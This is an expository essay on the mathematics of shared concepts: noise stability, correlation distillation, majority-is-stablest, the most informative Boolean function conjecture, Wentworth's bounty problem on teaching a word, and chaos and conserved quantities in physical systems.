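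A function that is insensitive to random errors on average can also still be sensitive to errors that someone chooses deliberately, such as the noise that makes an image classifier report a toaster. In a majority vote decided by a million coin flips, 10,000 random errors change the result only about 6% of the time. But the typical margin is about 800 votes, so someone who can pick which votes to change needs to change only about 400 to reverse the result.

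## Which functions separate observers can agree on

Noise stability compares a function's output on one string with its output on a damaged copy. In Wentworth's argument, at least two agents each have their own damaged copy and must reach the same answer without communicating. Information theorists call this situation non-interactive correlation distillation.

In the usual version, Alice receives a string of data X and outputs a bit f(X), while Bob receives a related string Y and outputs a bit g(Y). They want their bits to match as often as possible. They can choose f and g together beforehand, but they can't communicate once the data arrive. Both functions must be balanced, so neither Alice nor Bob can always output the same bit.

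### Agreeing every time

Peter Gács and János Körner found in 1973 which features two observers can agree on with certainty. Their result can be explained with a graph that has a line between a string Alice might see and a string Bob might see whenever the two can occur together. f and g must give the same output at both ends of each line, so the output is the same throughout each cluster of connected strings and can differ only between clusters. The label of the cluster is the Gács–Körner common part of X and Y. The features that Alice and Bob can always agree on are exactly the functions of this label.

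Suppose a dealer draws a playing card, tells Alice its suit, and tells Bob its colour and whether it is a picture card. Hearts and diamonds occur only with Bob's red descriptions, and clubs and spades only with his black ones, so the common part is the colour. But if Bob mishears the colour once in a thousand draws, hearts can occur with a black description. All the cards are then in one cluster, and the only features Alice and Bob are certain to agree on are constants.

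Independent errors in a string of bits have the same effect, because they can turn any string into any other. Let X be a million fair coin flips, and let Y be a copy in which each flip has a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong. Knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X from a million bits to about 0.03. Even so, Alice and Bob are not certain to agree on any balanced feature. Missing inputs cause the same problem, since there is always some chance that Bob sees nothing.

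Agents with noisy senses therefore can't share any feature perfectly, so Wentworth can only require that they usually agree. Researchers looking for concepts common to different sensors also relax the definition. In *Gács–Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (2022), Kleinman, Achille and colleagues trained neural networks on pairs of related images or videos to separate what both members of a pair share from what only one contains. But their networks learn from both members at once, whereas a person and a camera have no access to each other's data.

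### A limit on approximate agreement

As with noise stability, two balanced bits with correlation c agree with probability ½ + ½c. We can bound c from above by letting Alice and Bob output any numbers instead of only +1 and −1, as long as each person's outputs have mean 0 and mean square 1. The highest correlation they can then reach is the maximal correlation of X and Y, which Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi studied. Balanced bits meet both conditions, so their correlation can't exceed this maximum.

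Maximal correlation doesn't rise when Alice and Bob receive more independent inputs of the same kind. If one of Alice's inputs has a maximal correlation of 0.64 with Bob's version of it, a million such inputs also have a maximal correlation of 0.64 with Bob's versions. However much of this data they collect, they can't agree on a balanced bit more than 82% of the time.

Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1975 that if the maximal correlation is ρ, the best correlation between the observers' bits is between (2/π)·arcsin ρ and ρ, as Kamath and colleagues state the result. The lower figure comes from having each observer turn every input into a number, add the numbers and output the sign of the total. With many inputs, the two totals together approximately follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ. We can picture them as the position of a random point in a plane, measured along two directions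 separated by an angle whose cosine is ρ. The chance that the totals have opposite signs is this angle divided by 180°.

Now suppose Alice and Bob both see noisy copies of the same coin flips, and each independently gets 10% of them wrong. Their versions of a flip match if both are right or both are wrong. This happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the correlation is 0.64. The angle with cosine 0.64 is about 50°, so if each takes the majority of a large number of flips, their results differ about 50/180 = 28% of the time.

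| Feature that both observers compute | Correlation | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Single input | 0.64 | 82% |
| Majority of three inputs | 0.55 | 77% |
| Majority of very many inputs | 0.44 | 72% |
| Parity of three inputs | 0.26 | 63% |
| Parity of very many inputs | 0 | 50% |

The single input reaches the upper limit, so two observers can't do better by pooling inputs to correct their errors. A majority vote removes errors when the votes are repeated measurements of one thing, but here each input is a separate coin flip. A vote among them is often nearly tied, and then a few errors decide it.

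For many other relationships between X and Y, the best correlation is harder to find. Kamath and colleagues note that nobody knows its exact value even for some simple ones, and that researchers didn't show until 2016 that a computer could calculate it at all.

### Many observers of one source

Mossel and O'Donnell, in *Coin flipping from a cosmic source*, studied the same problem with any number of observers. A source such as a satellite broadcasts n random bits to k people, each of whom receives each bit wrongly with probability ε. Without communicating, they all try to derive the same fair coin flip from what they received. If they could do this reliably, they could use the shared flips as a secret key.

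With two or three observers, the best method is for all of them to copy the same input. The proof for two observers uses the functions' Fourier expansions, which have no constant term because the functions are balanced. If both observers compute the same parity of d inputs, the average product of their results is (1 − 2ε)^(2d). The correlation between the outputs is therefore

Σ f̂(S)·ĝ(S)·(1 − 2ε)^(2|S|),

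where S runs over all nonempty sets of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f̂(S) and ĝ(S) are the two functions' coefficients for the parity of S.

The squares of each function's coefficients add up to 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum is at most (1 − 2ε)². It reaches this value only if f and g are the same function and contain only terms of degree 1. Flipping one input of such a function changes its value by twice that input's coefficient. The output can only stay the same or change by 2, so every coefficient must be 0, 1 or −1. Since their squares add up to 1, exactly one coefficient is nonzero. The function therefore copies or negates a single input.

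If three observers all give the same output, three pairs agree. Otherwise, exactly one pair agrees. Maximizing the probability of unanimity is therefore equivalent to maximizing the expected number of agreeing pairs, and the proof for two observers applies to each pair. This argument fails for four observers because a three-to-one split and a two-to-two split have different numbers of agreeing pairs.

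The table gives the probability that all the observers agree when each gets 10% of the inputs wrong.

| Observers | Single input | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 77% | 72% |
| 3 | 73% | 66% | 58% |
| 10 | 35% | 30% | 29% |
| 15 | 20.6% | 20.7% | 23% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 6% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1.5% | 7% |

Copying one input fails if any observer has that input wrong, and with 100 observers someone almost certainly does. With majority, the chance of unanimity depends on the source string. If the source is three 1s, an observer gets the majority wrong only when at least two inputs are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time. If the source has two 1s and a 0, an observer gets the majority wrong 17% of the time. A large group will therefore hardly ever agree about a close vote, but it has a reasonable chance of agreeing about a one-sided vote.

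Mossel and O'Donnell proved that for any fixed odd n, taking the majority of all n inputs is the best way to reach unanimity once there are enough observers. If n can grow with the number of observers, k, the probability of unanimity falls only as a power of k. Later work found the exact power, 4ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)². At an error rate of ε = 10%, this is about 0.56, so ten times as many observers reduces the probability to roughly a quarter. If the observers instead all copy one input, each extra observer multiplies the probability by about 0.9.

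This depends on everyone receiving the broadcast directly. If the observers instead form a chain, where each receives a noisy version of the previous one's string, the probability of agreement falls exponentially no matter how many inputs they pool.

The best method also depends on the observers' goal. If they want as many pairs as possible to agree, copying one input is best for any number of observers, by the argument used for three. Most conversations involve only a few people, and a word can be useful even if someone in a group of a hundred would apply it differently. The result about large groups seems more relevant to things everybody has to treat alike, such as a stop signal, than to ordinary vocabulary.

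Mossel and O'Donnell also proved that, for any number of observers, the best way to reach unanimity is for everyone to use the same function. Wentworth assumes that agents who share a feature compute the same thing. In this setting, agents who only want to match each other would choose to do so.

### When one observer is missing most of the data

The comparison changes if inputs are missing and the observers know which ones. Suppose Alice sees the whole string and Bob sees each input with probability p. Φ_p then measures how well Bob can predict Alice's output, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (certainty).

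For a single input, Φ_p = p. For a majority vote over many inputs, the total of the visible votes has a correlation of √p with the total of all votes, and Φ_p approaches (2/π)·arcsin √p. No function can exceed the maximal correlation, which is √p.

| Share of inputs Bob sees | Φ for a single input | Φ for a large majority | Upper limit √p | Bob guesses right (single input / majority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
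| 1% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 50.5% / 53% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 55% / 60% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 75% / 75% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 95% / 90% |

Majority and a single input do equally well when Bob sees half of the inputs (p = ½). When he sees fewer, majority is better because every input he sees gives him a little evidence about the total, while most inputs tell him nothing about the one Alice copies. O'Donnell and Wright proved in 2012 that a single input is the best feature when p is above ½. They conjectured that when p is below ½ and n is odd, no balanced function does better than majority over all n inputs.

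The conjecture is false. In *Counterexample to majority optimality in NICD with erasures*, Ivanisvili and Xie (2025) describe asking GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI language model, to look for counterexamples in a public list of open problems. After some numerical experiments, it suggested a weighted vote among five inputs. Up to reordering and negating inputs, two voters are heavy and three are light. If the heavy voters agree, they decide the result. Otherwise, the majority of the light voters decides.

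Ivanisvili and Xie checked the example by hand for p = 0.4. A majority of three light voters has Φ = 0.424 at this p, and there are four cases to add up:

- Bob sees both heavy votes and they agree (probability 0.08). He knows the output, which contributes 0.08.
- Bob sees both heavy votes and they disagree (0.08). Everything depends on the light voters, which contributes 0.08 × 0.424.
- Bob sees one heavy vote (0.48). The other heavy voter agrees with it half the time, and his evidence averages ½, which contributes 0.24.
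- Bob sees neither heavy vote (0.36). The light voters matter only half the time, which contributes 0.36 × ½ × 0.424.

The total is 0.43024, while majority on five inputs gives 0.42904. Bob's chance of guessing correctly is only 0.06 percentage points higher, but that is enough to refute the conjecture.

Kamath and colleagues then showed that the conjecture fails almost everywhere. The five-bit function differs from majority on only two strings, those in which both heavy voters oppose all three light ones. For larger odd n, they likewise reversed majority's output on two strings, one where the vote is as close as possible and its mirror image. The altered function beats majority for every p between 4/((n − 3)² + 6) and ½. For 101 inputs, this range starts at about 0.04%, where Bob sees on average about one twenty-fifth of an input. They also proved that majority is the best balanced function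 when p is below 2/((n + 2)(n − 1)), or about 0.02% for 101 inputs.

The exact formula for the difference also implies that the altered function's advantage is less than 1/2^(n − 2). For 101 inputs this is less than 10⁻²⁹, which is too small for any agent to notice, so the failure of the original conjecture makes no practical difference to which concepts agents could share. At p = 0.4, the majority function on many inputs also has a higher Φ than the five-bit function, at about 0.436.

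For shared concepts, it is more useful to ask whether some quite different function does noticeably better than a large vote. Kamath and colleagues conjecture that none does. Their refined conjecture is that no balanced function of an odd number of inputs has Φ_p above (2/π)·arcsin √p when p is below ½. This appears to be still open as of early December 2026. The proven upper limit of √p does not rule out a noticeably better function, since at p = 0.1 it would allow Bob to be right 66% of the time, compared with 60% for majority.

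### Information instead of agreement

Bob might keep his whole noisy string instead of reducing it to one guess. In 2013, Courtade and Kumar conjectured that, of all one-bit functions f(X), one that copies a single input bit has the most mutual information with the noisy copy Y. With an error rate of ε, copying one bit gives 1 − H₂(ε) bits, where H₂(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. At 10% error this is 0.53 bits, compared with about 0.38 bits for the majority value of many input bits.

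The theorem about matching bits doesn't settle this question, because Bob may learn more from his full string than any single guess could express. Mahdavifar and Beirami (2026), in *The Most Informative Bit and Beyond*, point out that the parity of two noisy bits can contain information that neither bit has alone. The question is especially difficult when the noise is very slight, because many functions almost tie. Vu and Tran (2026), in *Dictators are most informative*, give the example of parity, whose information approaches that of a single input as the noise disappears, even though the parity of two or more inputs matches any given input only half the time.

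Several groups proved the conjecture in September 2026. Vu and Tran coordinated the release of their proof with another team. *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (Chen, Gohari and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof fully verified in Lean, a proof-checking language. Mahdavifar and Beirami used generative AI to produce the detailed derivations in a third proof. OpenAI released two more proofs on 6 October, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result alongside the Hellinger conjecture, an inequality that implies it.

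Mahdavifar and Beirami prove that if a yes-or-no function carries more information than a single input at some noise level, its advantage must keep growing as the noise decreases. But with no noise, a single input carries one full bit, the most any yes-or-no function can carry, so the advantage can't have existed.

Kramer and Saglam (2026), in *On the most informative Boolean function under noise*, found a much shorter proof by induction on the number of inputs. Fixing one input usually leaves a function that is no longer balanced, so they needed a bound that takes the imbalance into account. If the output is 1 with probability μ, their bound on the information is

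(1 − 2ε)²·H₂(μ) − [(1 − 2ε)² − 1 + H₂(ε)]·4μ(1 − μ).

For a balanced output, this bound reduces to the 1 − H₂(ε) bits that a single input gives. At 10% error, a feature that is true one time in ten can carry at most 0.26 bits. The bound is useful for thinking about concepts because most words apply to only a small share of things, and many theorems about agreement cover only balanced functions.

Vu and Tran also state that any function close to the maximum must be close to a single input. However, the constant in their bound is so large that, at 10% error, the bound applies only to functions within a billionth of a bit of the maximum. It doesn't rule out a very different kind of function doing almost as well.

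Agents use many concepts at once, but the result for one bit does not extend to long descriptions. Mahdavifar and Beirami proved that when Alice can report 8 or more bits, copying that many inputs isn't always best. In their counterexamples, Alice uses an error-correcting code, a set of strings chosen to be well spread out, and reports which string is nearest to her data, so every reported bit can depend on several inputs. They found no counterexample for 2 to 7 bits, and conjecture that copying is optimal there. So even with independent coin flips, the best large set of features need not consist of the best individual features.

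### When pooling many inputs wins

When two observers see most of the data, the most reliable balanced feature is a copy of one input, such as a single pixel, so insensitivity alone is a poor way to find useful concepts. Pooling inputs is better if most inputs are missing, if many observers must all agree, or if no single input is allowed much influence.

This last case follows from the "majority is stablest" theorem, which Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz published in 2010. If every input of a balanced function has low influence, the function's noise stability at correlation ρ is at most (2/π)·arcsin ρ plus an error that shrinks to zero as the largest influence does. Two observers who each get 10% of the inputs wrong can therefore agree on such a feature at most about 72% of the time, and a majority vote over many inputs reaches that rate.

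The proof replaces each coin flip with a bell-curve variable that has the same average and spread. If no input matters much, this hardly changes the function's stability, much as a sum of many small independent effects follows a bell curve whatever the effects are. Christer Borell had already shown that, for bell-curve inputs, the most stable way to divide the possible strings into two equal halves is a flat cut, which amounts to a weighted vote. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) includes a robust version, in which any function that is nearly as stable as possible for bell-curve inputs must be close to a weighted vote. Mossel extended the original theorem to missing inputs, so low-influence functions can't be noticeably more stable than a majority vote over many inputs in that case either.

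It is reasonable to exclude dominant inputs when the agents have different sensors. All these theorems pair each of Alice's inputs with a noisy version of the same input in Bob's string. A person's retina and a camera have no such pairing, and two people looking at an apple from opposite sides of a table may not receive light from any common point on its surface. Observers with no inputs in common can't copy the same one, but each can still combine many inputs that depend on the apple.

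Assuming that inputs are independent also makes pooling look less useful. Suppose that three inputs all come from one coin flip, and each observer still gets each input wrong 10% of the time. An observer who takes the majority of the three gets the coin wrong only 2.8% of the time, so two observers agree with probability 94.6%, compared with 82% if they copy one input. Majority is a good feature here only because the three inputs have a common cause. Real objects affect many pixels at once, so they are more like this coin than like a row of separate ones.

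Finally, Alice and Bob could choose their functions together before seeing any data, whereas agents are supposed to arrive at natural abstractions separately. If each agent copies one of a million inputs, chosen at random, they have a one-in-a-million chance of picking the same one, and otherwise they agree only half the time. To share a single-input feature, one of them would first have to tell the other which input to use. A majority vote treats all inputs alike, so agents who use the same convention for 0 and 1 don't have to agree on an input.

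## Teaching a word to someone who sees less

A child learning to talk can't agree with its parents in advance on which function a word stands for, so it has to work this out from examples. Wentworth turned this into a mathematical problem in the 2023 post *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem* and called it a very rough model of how people coordinate on language. Alice has in mind a function that takes an image and returns 1 if it contains an apple. She points at random things around her, saying "apple" for some and something else for the rest. Baby Bob has to infer the function, though he doesn't see everything that Alice sees.

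Formally, Alice picks a function f of n bits with probability P[f]. Nature then draws m strings x₁, …, xₘ, each bit a fair coin flip, and for each string a random set Sᵢ of s positions. For each example, Bob sees which positions are in Sᵢ, the bits of xᵢ at those positions, and the label f(xᵢ). Call everything he sees Y. The channel's capacity is the most information, on average, that Y can give him about Alice's choice:

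C = max over P[f] of I(f;Y).

The prize was for a human-understandable description of the best P[f], including which functions get the highest probability and which get zero. Wentworth expected Alice to pick mostly insensitive functions, because Bob would mostly be unable to tell sensitive ones apart.

Bob can learn which function Alice means and still usually be unable to tell its value on a new string. Suppose n = 20, Bob sees ten bits of each string, and Alice's function is the parity of either the first ten bits or the last ten. About once in 184,756 examples, Bob sees exactly the first ten bits and can check whether their parity matches the label. After a few million examples, he will almost certainly know which function Alice means, but he will still nearly always have to guess its value on a new string with ten bits hidden. Conversely, two functions that differ on one string in a million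 would work equally well as the meaning of a word, but confusing them counts as a failure in the definition of capacity.

### Unlimited examples

Joe Benton posted an answer for the case where m is very large. Every set of s positions then comes up many times, with every combination of values at those positions. Fixing the values at s positions picks out a slice of the possible strings, and Bob can work out how many strings in a slice have the output 1 from the share of 1s among its labels. He learns this count for every slice and nothing else. Functions with the same counts form a class whose members he can't tell apart, however many examples he sees.

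With two input bits and one visible, there are 16 functions and four slices, each containing two strings.

| Function | 1s where x₁ = 0 | 1s where x₁ = 1 | 1s where x₂ = 0 | 1s where x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity negated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose two functions have the same counts but differ on 00, where the first outputs 0 and the second 1. Since their counts for x₁ = 0 match, the first must output 1 on 01 and the second 0. By the same reasoning for x₂ = 0, the first must output 1 on 10 and the second 0. On 11, the first must then output 0 and the second 1. The first function is therefore parity and the second its negation. Starting from any other string gives the same pair, so the 16 functions fall into 15 classes.

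Bob learns the class exactly, so the information he receives is the entropy of the class. This is highest when all 15 classes are equally likely, which gives a capacity of log₂ 15, or about 3.91 bits. Picking all 16 functions equally often would give 3.875 bits, because the class containing parity would come up twice as often as each of the others.

Alice can divide a class's probability among its members as she likes. Benton's version spreads it evenly, so each function's probability is inversely proportional to the size of its class, and parity and its negation get 1/30 each. But Alice could also drop one of the two. Another commenter proved that this never reduces the mutual information, for any number of examples. If f₁ and f₂ give Bob the same distribution of observations, moving all of f₂'s probability to f₁ leaves H(Y) unchanged, and H(Y|f) too, since Y is equally uncertain under either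 function.

This applies to every parity of more than s inputs, because Bob never sees all of its inputs and its labels look to him like independent coin flips. When Bob sees ten of 20 bits, all 431,910 such parities and their negations belong to one class, and Alice needs at most one function from that class.

At the other extreme, some functions are the only members of their class. Learning theorists had studied these in a closely related setting. *On Restricted-Focus-of-Attention Learnability of Boolean Functions*, by Birkendorf, Dichterman and colleagues, considers a learner who sees only k attributes of each example but chooses which ones. Its example is medical research where doctors can run only a few tests on each patient. Diakonikolas and Kane (2018) explain in *Degree-d Chow Parameters Robustly Determine Degree-d PTFs (and Algorithmic Applications)* that when the strings are uniformly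 random, such a learner can find out only the function's Fourier coefficients for parities of up to k inputs. With k = s, these coefficients contain the same information as Benton's counts.

C. K. Chow proved in 1961 that no other function shares a weighted vote's coefficients for single inputs. Jehoshua Bruck extended this to votes in which each ballot is the parity of up to s inputs. To see why, suppose outputs are +1 or −1 and the vote's total on each string, p, is never zero. The output f is the sign of p, so p·f equals |p| everywhere. If g has the same coefficients as f up to degree s, then p·g has the same average as p·f, because p has no terms above degree s. But p·g can have the same average as |p| only if g has the same sign as p on every string, so g is identical to f.

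Majority therefore gets the highest probability that Benton's formula gives to any function, and so does the parity of exactly s inputs, which counts as a vote with a single ballot. Such a parity can be extremely sensitive, so the formula doesn't single out insensitive functions.

If few bits are hidden, the formula hardly favours some functions over others. Let K be the number of possible parities of up to s inputs, including the empty one. Bob learns K independent numbers about a table with 2ⁿ entries, so given those numbers, a suitable set of 2ⁿ − K entries determines the rest. Each class therefore contains at most 2^(2ⁿ − K) functions, and the capacity is at least K bits. For a million inputs with 50 hidden, 2ⁿ is about 10^301,030 and K is smaller by only about 10^231. Alice could pick from all possible functions at random and lose a negligible share of the capacity, although almost every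 function she picked would be useless to Bob as a word.

### A limited number of examples

This requires far more examples than there are possible strings, and no learner will ever see that many. With fewer examples, Wentworth's intuition is much closer to right. The strings are random whatever Alice picks, so only the labels carry information about f, and m examples can convey at most m bits. More precisely, each label conveys at most 1 bit minus the uncertainty Bob would still have about it if he knew f. If Alice uses only typical functions with 50 hidden bits, that difference is so small that she would need more than 10¹⁵ examples to convey a single bit.

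But insensitivity isn't the only thing that matters. If there is only one example, the best strategy is to pick one of the two constant functions with equal probability. The language then has one word that applies to everything and another that applies to nothing, and Bob learns one full bit, the most a label can convey.

One commenter pointed out that even the case s = 0, where Bob sees only labels, is not trivial. Only the share p of strings on which the function outputs 1 matters then, and Bob observes how many of his m labels are 1s. Information theorists call this the binomial channel. *Capacities and Optimal Input Distributions for Particle-Intensity Channels* (2020) shows how the values of p that Alice should use change as m grows. With one label, she uses only p = 0 and p = 1. With two, she adds p = ½. At m = 5 this middle value splits into two, and at m = 9 another value appears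 at ½. For two labels, she should use p = ½ with probability 2/17 and split the remaining probability equally between p = 0 and p = 1, which gives a capacity of log₂(17/8), about 1.09 bits.

*The Binomial Channel* (Favano, Baniasadi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best distribution of p is unique for every number of labels m, uses finitely many values, and always includes 0 and 1. Nobody yet knows exactly how many values it uses. For large m, the capacity is about ½ log₂(πm/2e) bits, so a thousand labels convey about 4.6 bits, enough to distinguish some 24 words. In statistics, a prior chosen to maximise the information expected from an experiment similarly settles on a handful of parameter values. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017) treats this as a way of selecting a simpler model, and *A scaling law from discrete to continuous solutions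 of channel capacity problems* (2017) adds that the best prior ignores combinations of parameters that the data can't measure.

When Bob sees some of the string, the best family of functions also depends on how many examples Alice has time to give. Suppose he sees 90% of a million bits. If her functions copy or negate a single input, each label conveys up to 0.9 bits, but there are only two million such functions, so Bob can never learn more than about 21 bits. She could instead use votes in which every input has a weight of +1 or −1, chosen at random. Each label would convey about 0.67 bits, but there are 2^1,000,000 ways to choose the weights. With ten examples, single inputs are better, because they convey about 9 bits and votes convey about 7. With a hundred, votes are better, because they convey about 67 bits and single inputs convey at most 21. So a larger vocabulary can be worth some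 loss of robustness, and a single measure of sensitivity isn't enough to determine which functions Alice should use.

Neither family has been proved optimal, and the problem with finite m and some visible bits appears to be unsolved. Benton expected it to be messy because Bob has to combine examples in which he saw different positions, and suggested simplifying it by showing him the same random positions every time. Bob's estimates of the counts are also imprecise when m is finite. Diakonikolas and Kane proved that sufficiently good estimates determine a vote of the kind Bruck studied to within a small error, and that the precision required doesn't depend on n. However, their proof requires extremely high precision, and they believe much less would be enough.

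Wentworth replied that Benton's answer qualified for at least some of the prize money, and that the amount would depend on what else was submitted before the deadline at the end of June. He added that a human-interpretable function for each class would strengthen the answer. He does not appear to have announced a final award.

### Why error-correcting codes don't solve it

Several commenters thought of error-correcting codes. Normally, a sender encodes each k-bit message as one of the code's well-spaced strings, so that a decoder can recover the message from a damaged copy. One commenter tried to build Alice's functions from such a code by having her apply the decoder to the whole string x to get k bits, then look up the label in a random table g with 2ᵏ entries. If Bob could decode the same k bits from the part of x he saw, each label would reveal one entry of the table, which is one full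 bit. As long as m was much smaller than 2^(k/2), he would rarely get an example for an entry he already knew.

The commenter who proposed this found that it fails. A decoder works because the sender transmits a codeword, and the damaged copy is still close to that codeword. Here x is random and usually far from every codeword, so a few hidden bits can change which codeword is nearest.

The simplest code divides x into 20 long blocks and decodes each by majority. If each block were a codeword, all 0s or all 1s, Bob could decode them perfectly with a tenth of the bits hidden. In random blocks, the counts of 0s and 1s are often close, so he gets each majority right only about 90% of the time. He gets all 20 right about 12% of the time, and because g is random, he gets an unrelated entry if he makes even one mistake.

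Another commenter suggested having Alice decode a random part of each string instead, repeat this several times, and take a majority vote. The commenter hoped the repeated attempts would agree often enough to divide the strings into stable groups. Nobody proved that they would, and close votes are as much of a problem as before.

The commenter whose construction failed wondered whether the fault was in the solution or in the problem, which uses random strings even though the world is not random. If the strings were damaged codewords, the construction would work, and Alice could teach Bob any function of the underlying message, including its parity. Parity depends on every bit of the message, but it can be recovered even when many bits of x are lost.

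### Apples in random pictures

Uniformly random strings also fit badly with the example that motivated the problem. A random image would look like television static and, as one commenter objected, would practically never contain an apple. Alice would label every example "not apple", and Bob couldn't distinguish her word from one that never applies. With any feasible number of examples, the best vocabulary would not include "apple".

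The obvious remedy is to draw the scenes from the images people actually encounter. Visible pixels would then help Bob guess hidden ones, but he would also need to know something about how scenes are distributed. Birkendorf and colleagues studied rules that check individual attributes in a fixed order and return the answer attached to the first one that matches. They found that a learner who knows the distribution can learn any such rule by seeing one attribute per example, while a learner who doesn't must see at least half of the attributes in each example.

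The same commenter pointed out that real teachers choose their examples. A parent teaching "apple" shows the child an apple rather than waiting for one to turn up. This removes the limit of one bit per example, because the choice of scene now conveys information along with the label. It may partly explain why children can learn a word from one or two examples. But if Alice controls the scene completely and Bob sees enough of it, they can cheat by agreeing on a code in which the pixels give her function's number in a long list. Bob could then learn even very sensitive functions from a few pictures, and the capacity would be a poor measure of which concepts are easy to share.

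## Chaos, conserved quantities and what stays predictable

Random strings and random tables are artificial examples, but Wentworth also expects sensitivity to details in the physical world, because of chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a law of motion that fits on one line can produce outcomes that depend on details nobody has measured.

### How billiard balls use up digits

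Wentworth's usual example is a frictionless billiard table. Suppose several balls of radius R lie in a row, and each one rolls a distance L before it hits the next. A player shoots the first ball along the row but gets the angle wrong by a tiny amount Δθ, so the ball arrives off-centre by about LΔθ. The balls' centres are 2R apart when they touch, and the second ball moves off along the line between the centres. Its direction is therefore wrong by about

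(L/2R)·Δθ.

The same factor applies at every later collision. Pool balls are about 57 mm wide, so gaps of 20 cm make the factor 3.5. If the player's aim is off by a millionth of a radian, the error is about 4.5° after nine collisions and 16° after ten. A ball more than about 13° off line misses the next one, so the eleventh collision never happens. Aiming a thousand times more precisely would add only five or six collisions. But if the gaps are narrower than the balls, the factor is below 1 and the errors shrink.

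Predictions of how air molecules move lose precision much faster. A molecule typically travels nearly 200 times its own width between collisions, so each collision removes more than two decimal digits of precision, and there are several billion collisions a second. Even measurements accurate to 20 digits, which quantum mechanics rules out, would stop being useful within a couple of nanoseconds.

A quantity can stay predictable even as its error grows. If a biologist counts 1,000 cells to within 1% and the number doubles every hour, the error after ten hours is about 10,000 cells, but that is still only 1% of the million or so cells there are by then. An angle, by contrast, has a limited range, so a prediction of it becomes useless once the error is as large as that range.

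The laws of motion for billiard balls are reversible, so someone who knew the present state exactly could predict the future exactly. A simpler reversible system shows how predictions can still fail. Its state is two numbers, x and y, between 0 and 1. Each step moves the first decimal digit of x to the front of y's decimal digits, and moving it back undoes the step. For example, if x = 0.8776134… and y = 0.0013617…, one step gives x = 0.776134… and y = 0.80013617….

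Now suppose an observer has measured the first seven digits of each number. After seven steps, they know nothing about x. After 20 steps, they still know 14 digits of y, but only the 14th to the 27th. The first 13, which determine roughly how large y is, came from digits of x that nobody measured. In a real gas, the known and unknown digits also mix, so the observer mostly knows about combinations of them, like knowing that two coins match without knowing how either landed.

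### Why a gas needs only a few variables

The total energy of the balls stays predictable. Frictionless, perfectly elastic collisions pass energy from ball to ball without changing the total, so someone who knows the total to two digits now will still know it to two digits after a billion collisions. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. For a gas, the corresponding quantities are energy, number of molecules and volume. Listing the position and velocity of every molecule in a mole of gas would take about 4 × 10²⁴ numbers, but these three quantities are enough to calculate the temperature and pressure of an ideal gas.

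Conserved quantities also let us predict what happens when someone interferes. Suppose ten small balls are bouncing around on a table, someone adds ten more at rest, and the table then slowly shrinks to half its area. The new balls halve the average energy and the moving walls double it again, so even without knowing where any ball was, we can predict that the final average will be about the same as at the start.

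A mechanism that responds to details can make the final energy harder to predict. If touching a small pad on the table releases more balls, the final energy depends on whether a ball touches the pad. But far enough ahead, someone with slightly imprecise measurements still can't do better than estimate the probability of a touch from the conserved quantities.

In *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, Wentworth concludes that even a superintelligence would make the same predictions about such a gas as a human scientist. Its measurements would also have limited precision, so it would track the conserved quantities and otherwise assume as little as possible. This leads to the Boltzmann distribution, which has the highest entropy of all distributions with the right average energy. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) similarly argues that some predictions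 are unreliable however intelligent the predictor is, and that these seem to include some predictions about human brains.

Wentworth's conclusion assumes that the billiard-ball model describes the gas well and that the predictions are far enough ahead for the unmeasured digits to determine the details. In the atmosphere, large-scale errors take days to grow, so a forecaster with better instruments can usefully track details that another forecaster can't.

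The gas also has to pass through the states that its conserved quantities allow, a property called ergodicity. The mathematician Corinna Ulcigrai explained to Plus, an online mathematics magazine, that ergodicity makes averages predictable even when individual paths are not. For example, it may be impossible to predict where a billiard ball will be much later, but one can accurately predict the share of time it spends in a given part of the table.

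Some systems have more conserved quantities than the usual energy, particle number and volume. Thomas (2006), in *Chaos is not a desk toy*, described a quantum version of Newton's cradle, the toy with swinging steel balls, in which hundreds of atoms kept moving back and forth after thousands of collisions. Identical balls moving along a line show why. When two of them collide, they swap velocities, so the list of velocities never changes. Energy, number and volume would therefore be a poor summary of this gas, and a superintelligence would want the whole list of velocities.

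Where the assumptions hold, agents end up with the same information but may express it in different variables. One might describe a gas by its energy, volume and number of molecules, and another by its temperature, pressure and volume. Either agent can calculate the other's variables from its own.

### Information passed along a chain

Wentworth extended this reasoning beyond gases in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. Each person hears only the previous person's version, so the mutual information between the original message and the current version can never increase along the line. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and far enough down the line each step loses almost no information.

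If each person in a chain gets a yes-or-no message wrong 1% of the time, the first listener has 0.92 bits of information about the original. The hundredth has about 0.013 bits and would guess the original correctly 57% of the time. A small loss at every step eventually destroys the message. But if everyone reliably preserves the number of words in a message, that number reaches the end of the chain even if the words are lost.

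The surviving information is in what Wentworth calls deterministic constraints, which are functions that have the same value for neighbouring versions:

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

In the party game, f could be the number of words. For a gas, the versions are the states of all the molecules at successive times, and f includes the energy. The chain can also run through space. Measuring a toaster's temperature from across the room depends on many layers of air, each of which affects the next. The air gets predictably cooler with distance, which can be corrected for, but random air currents destroy information.

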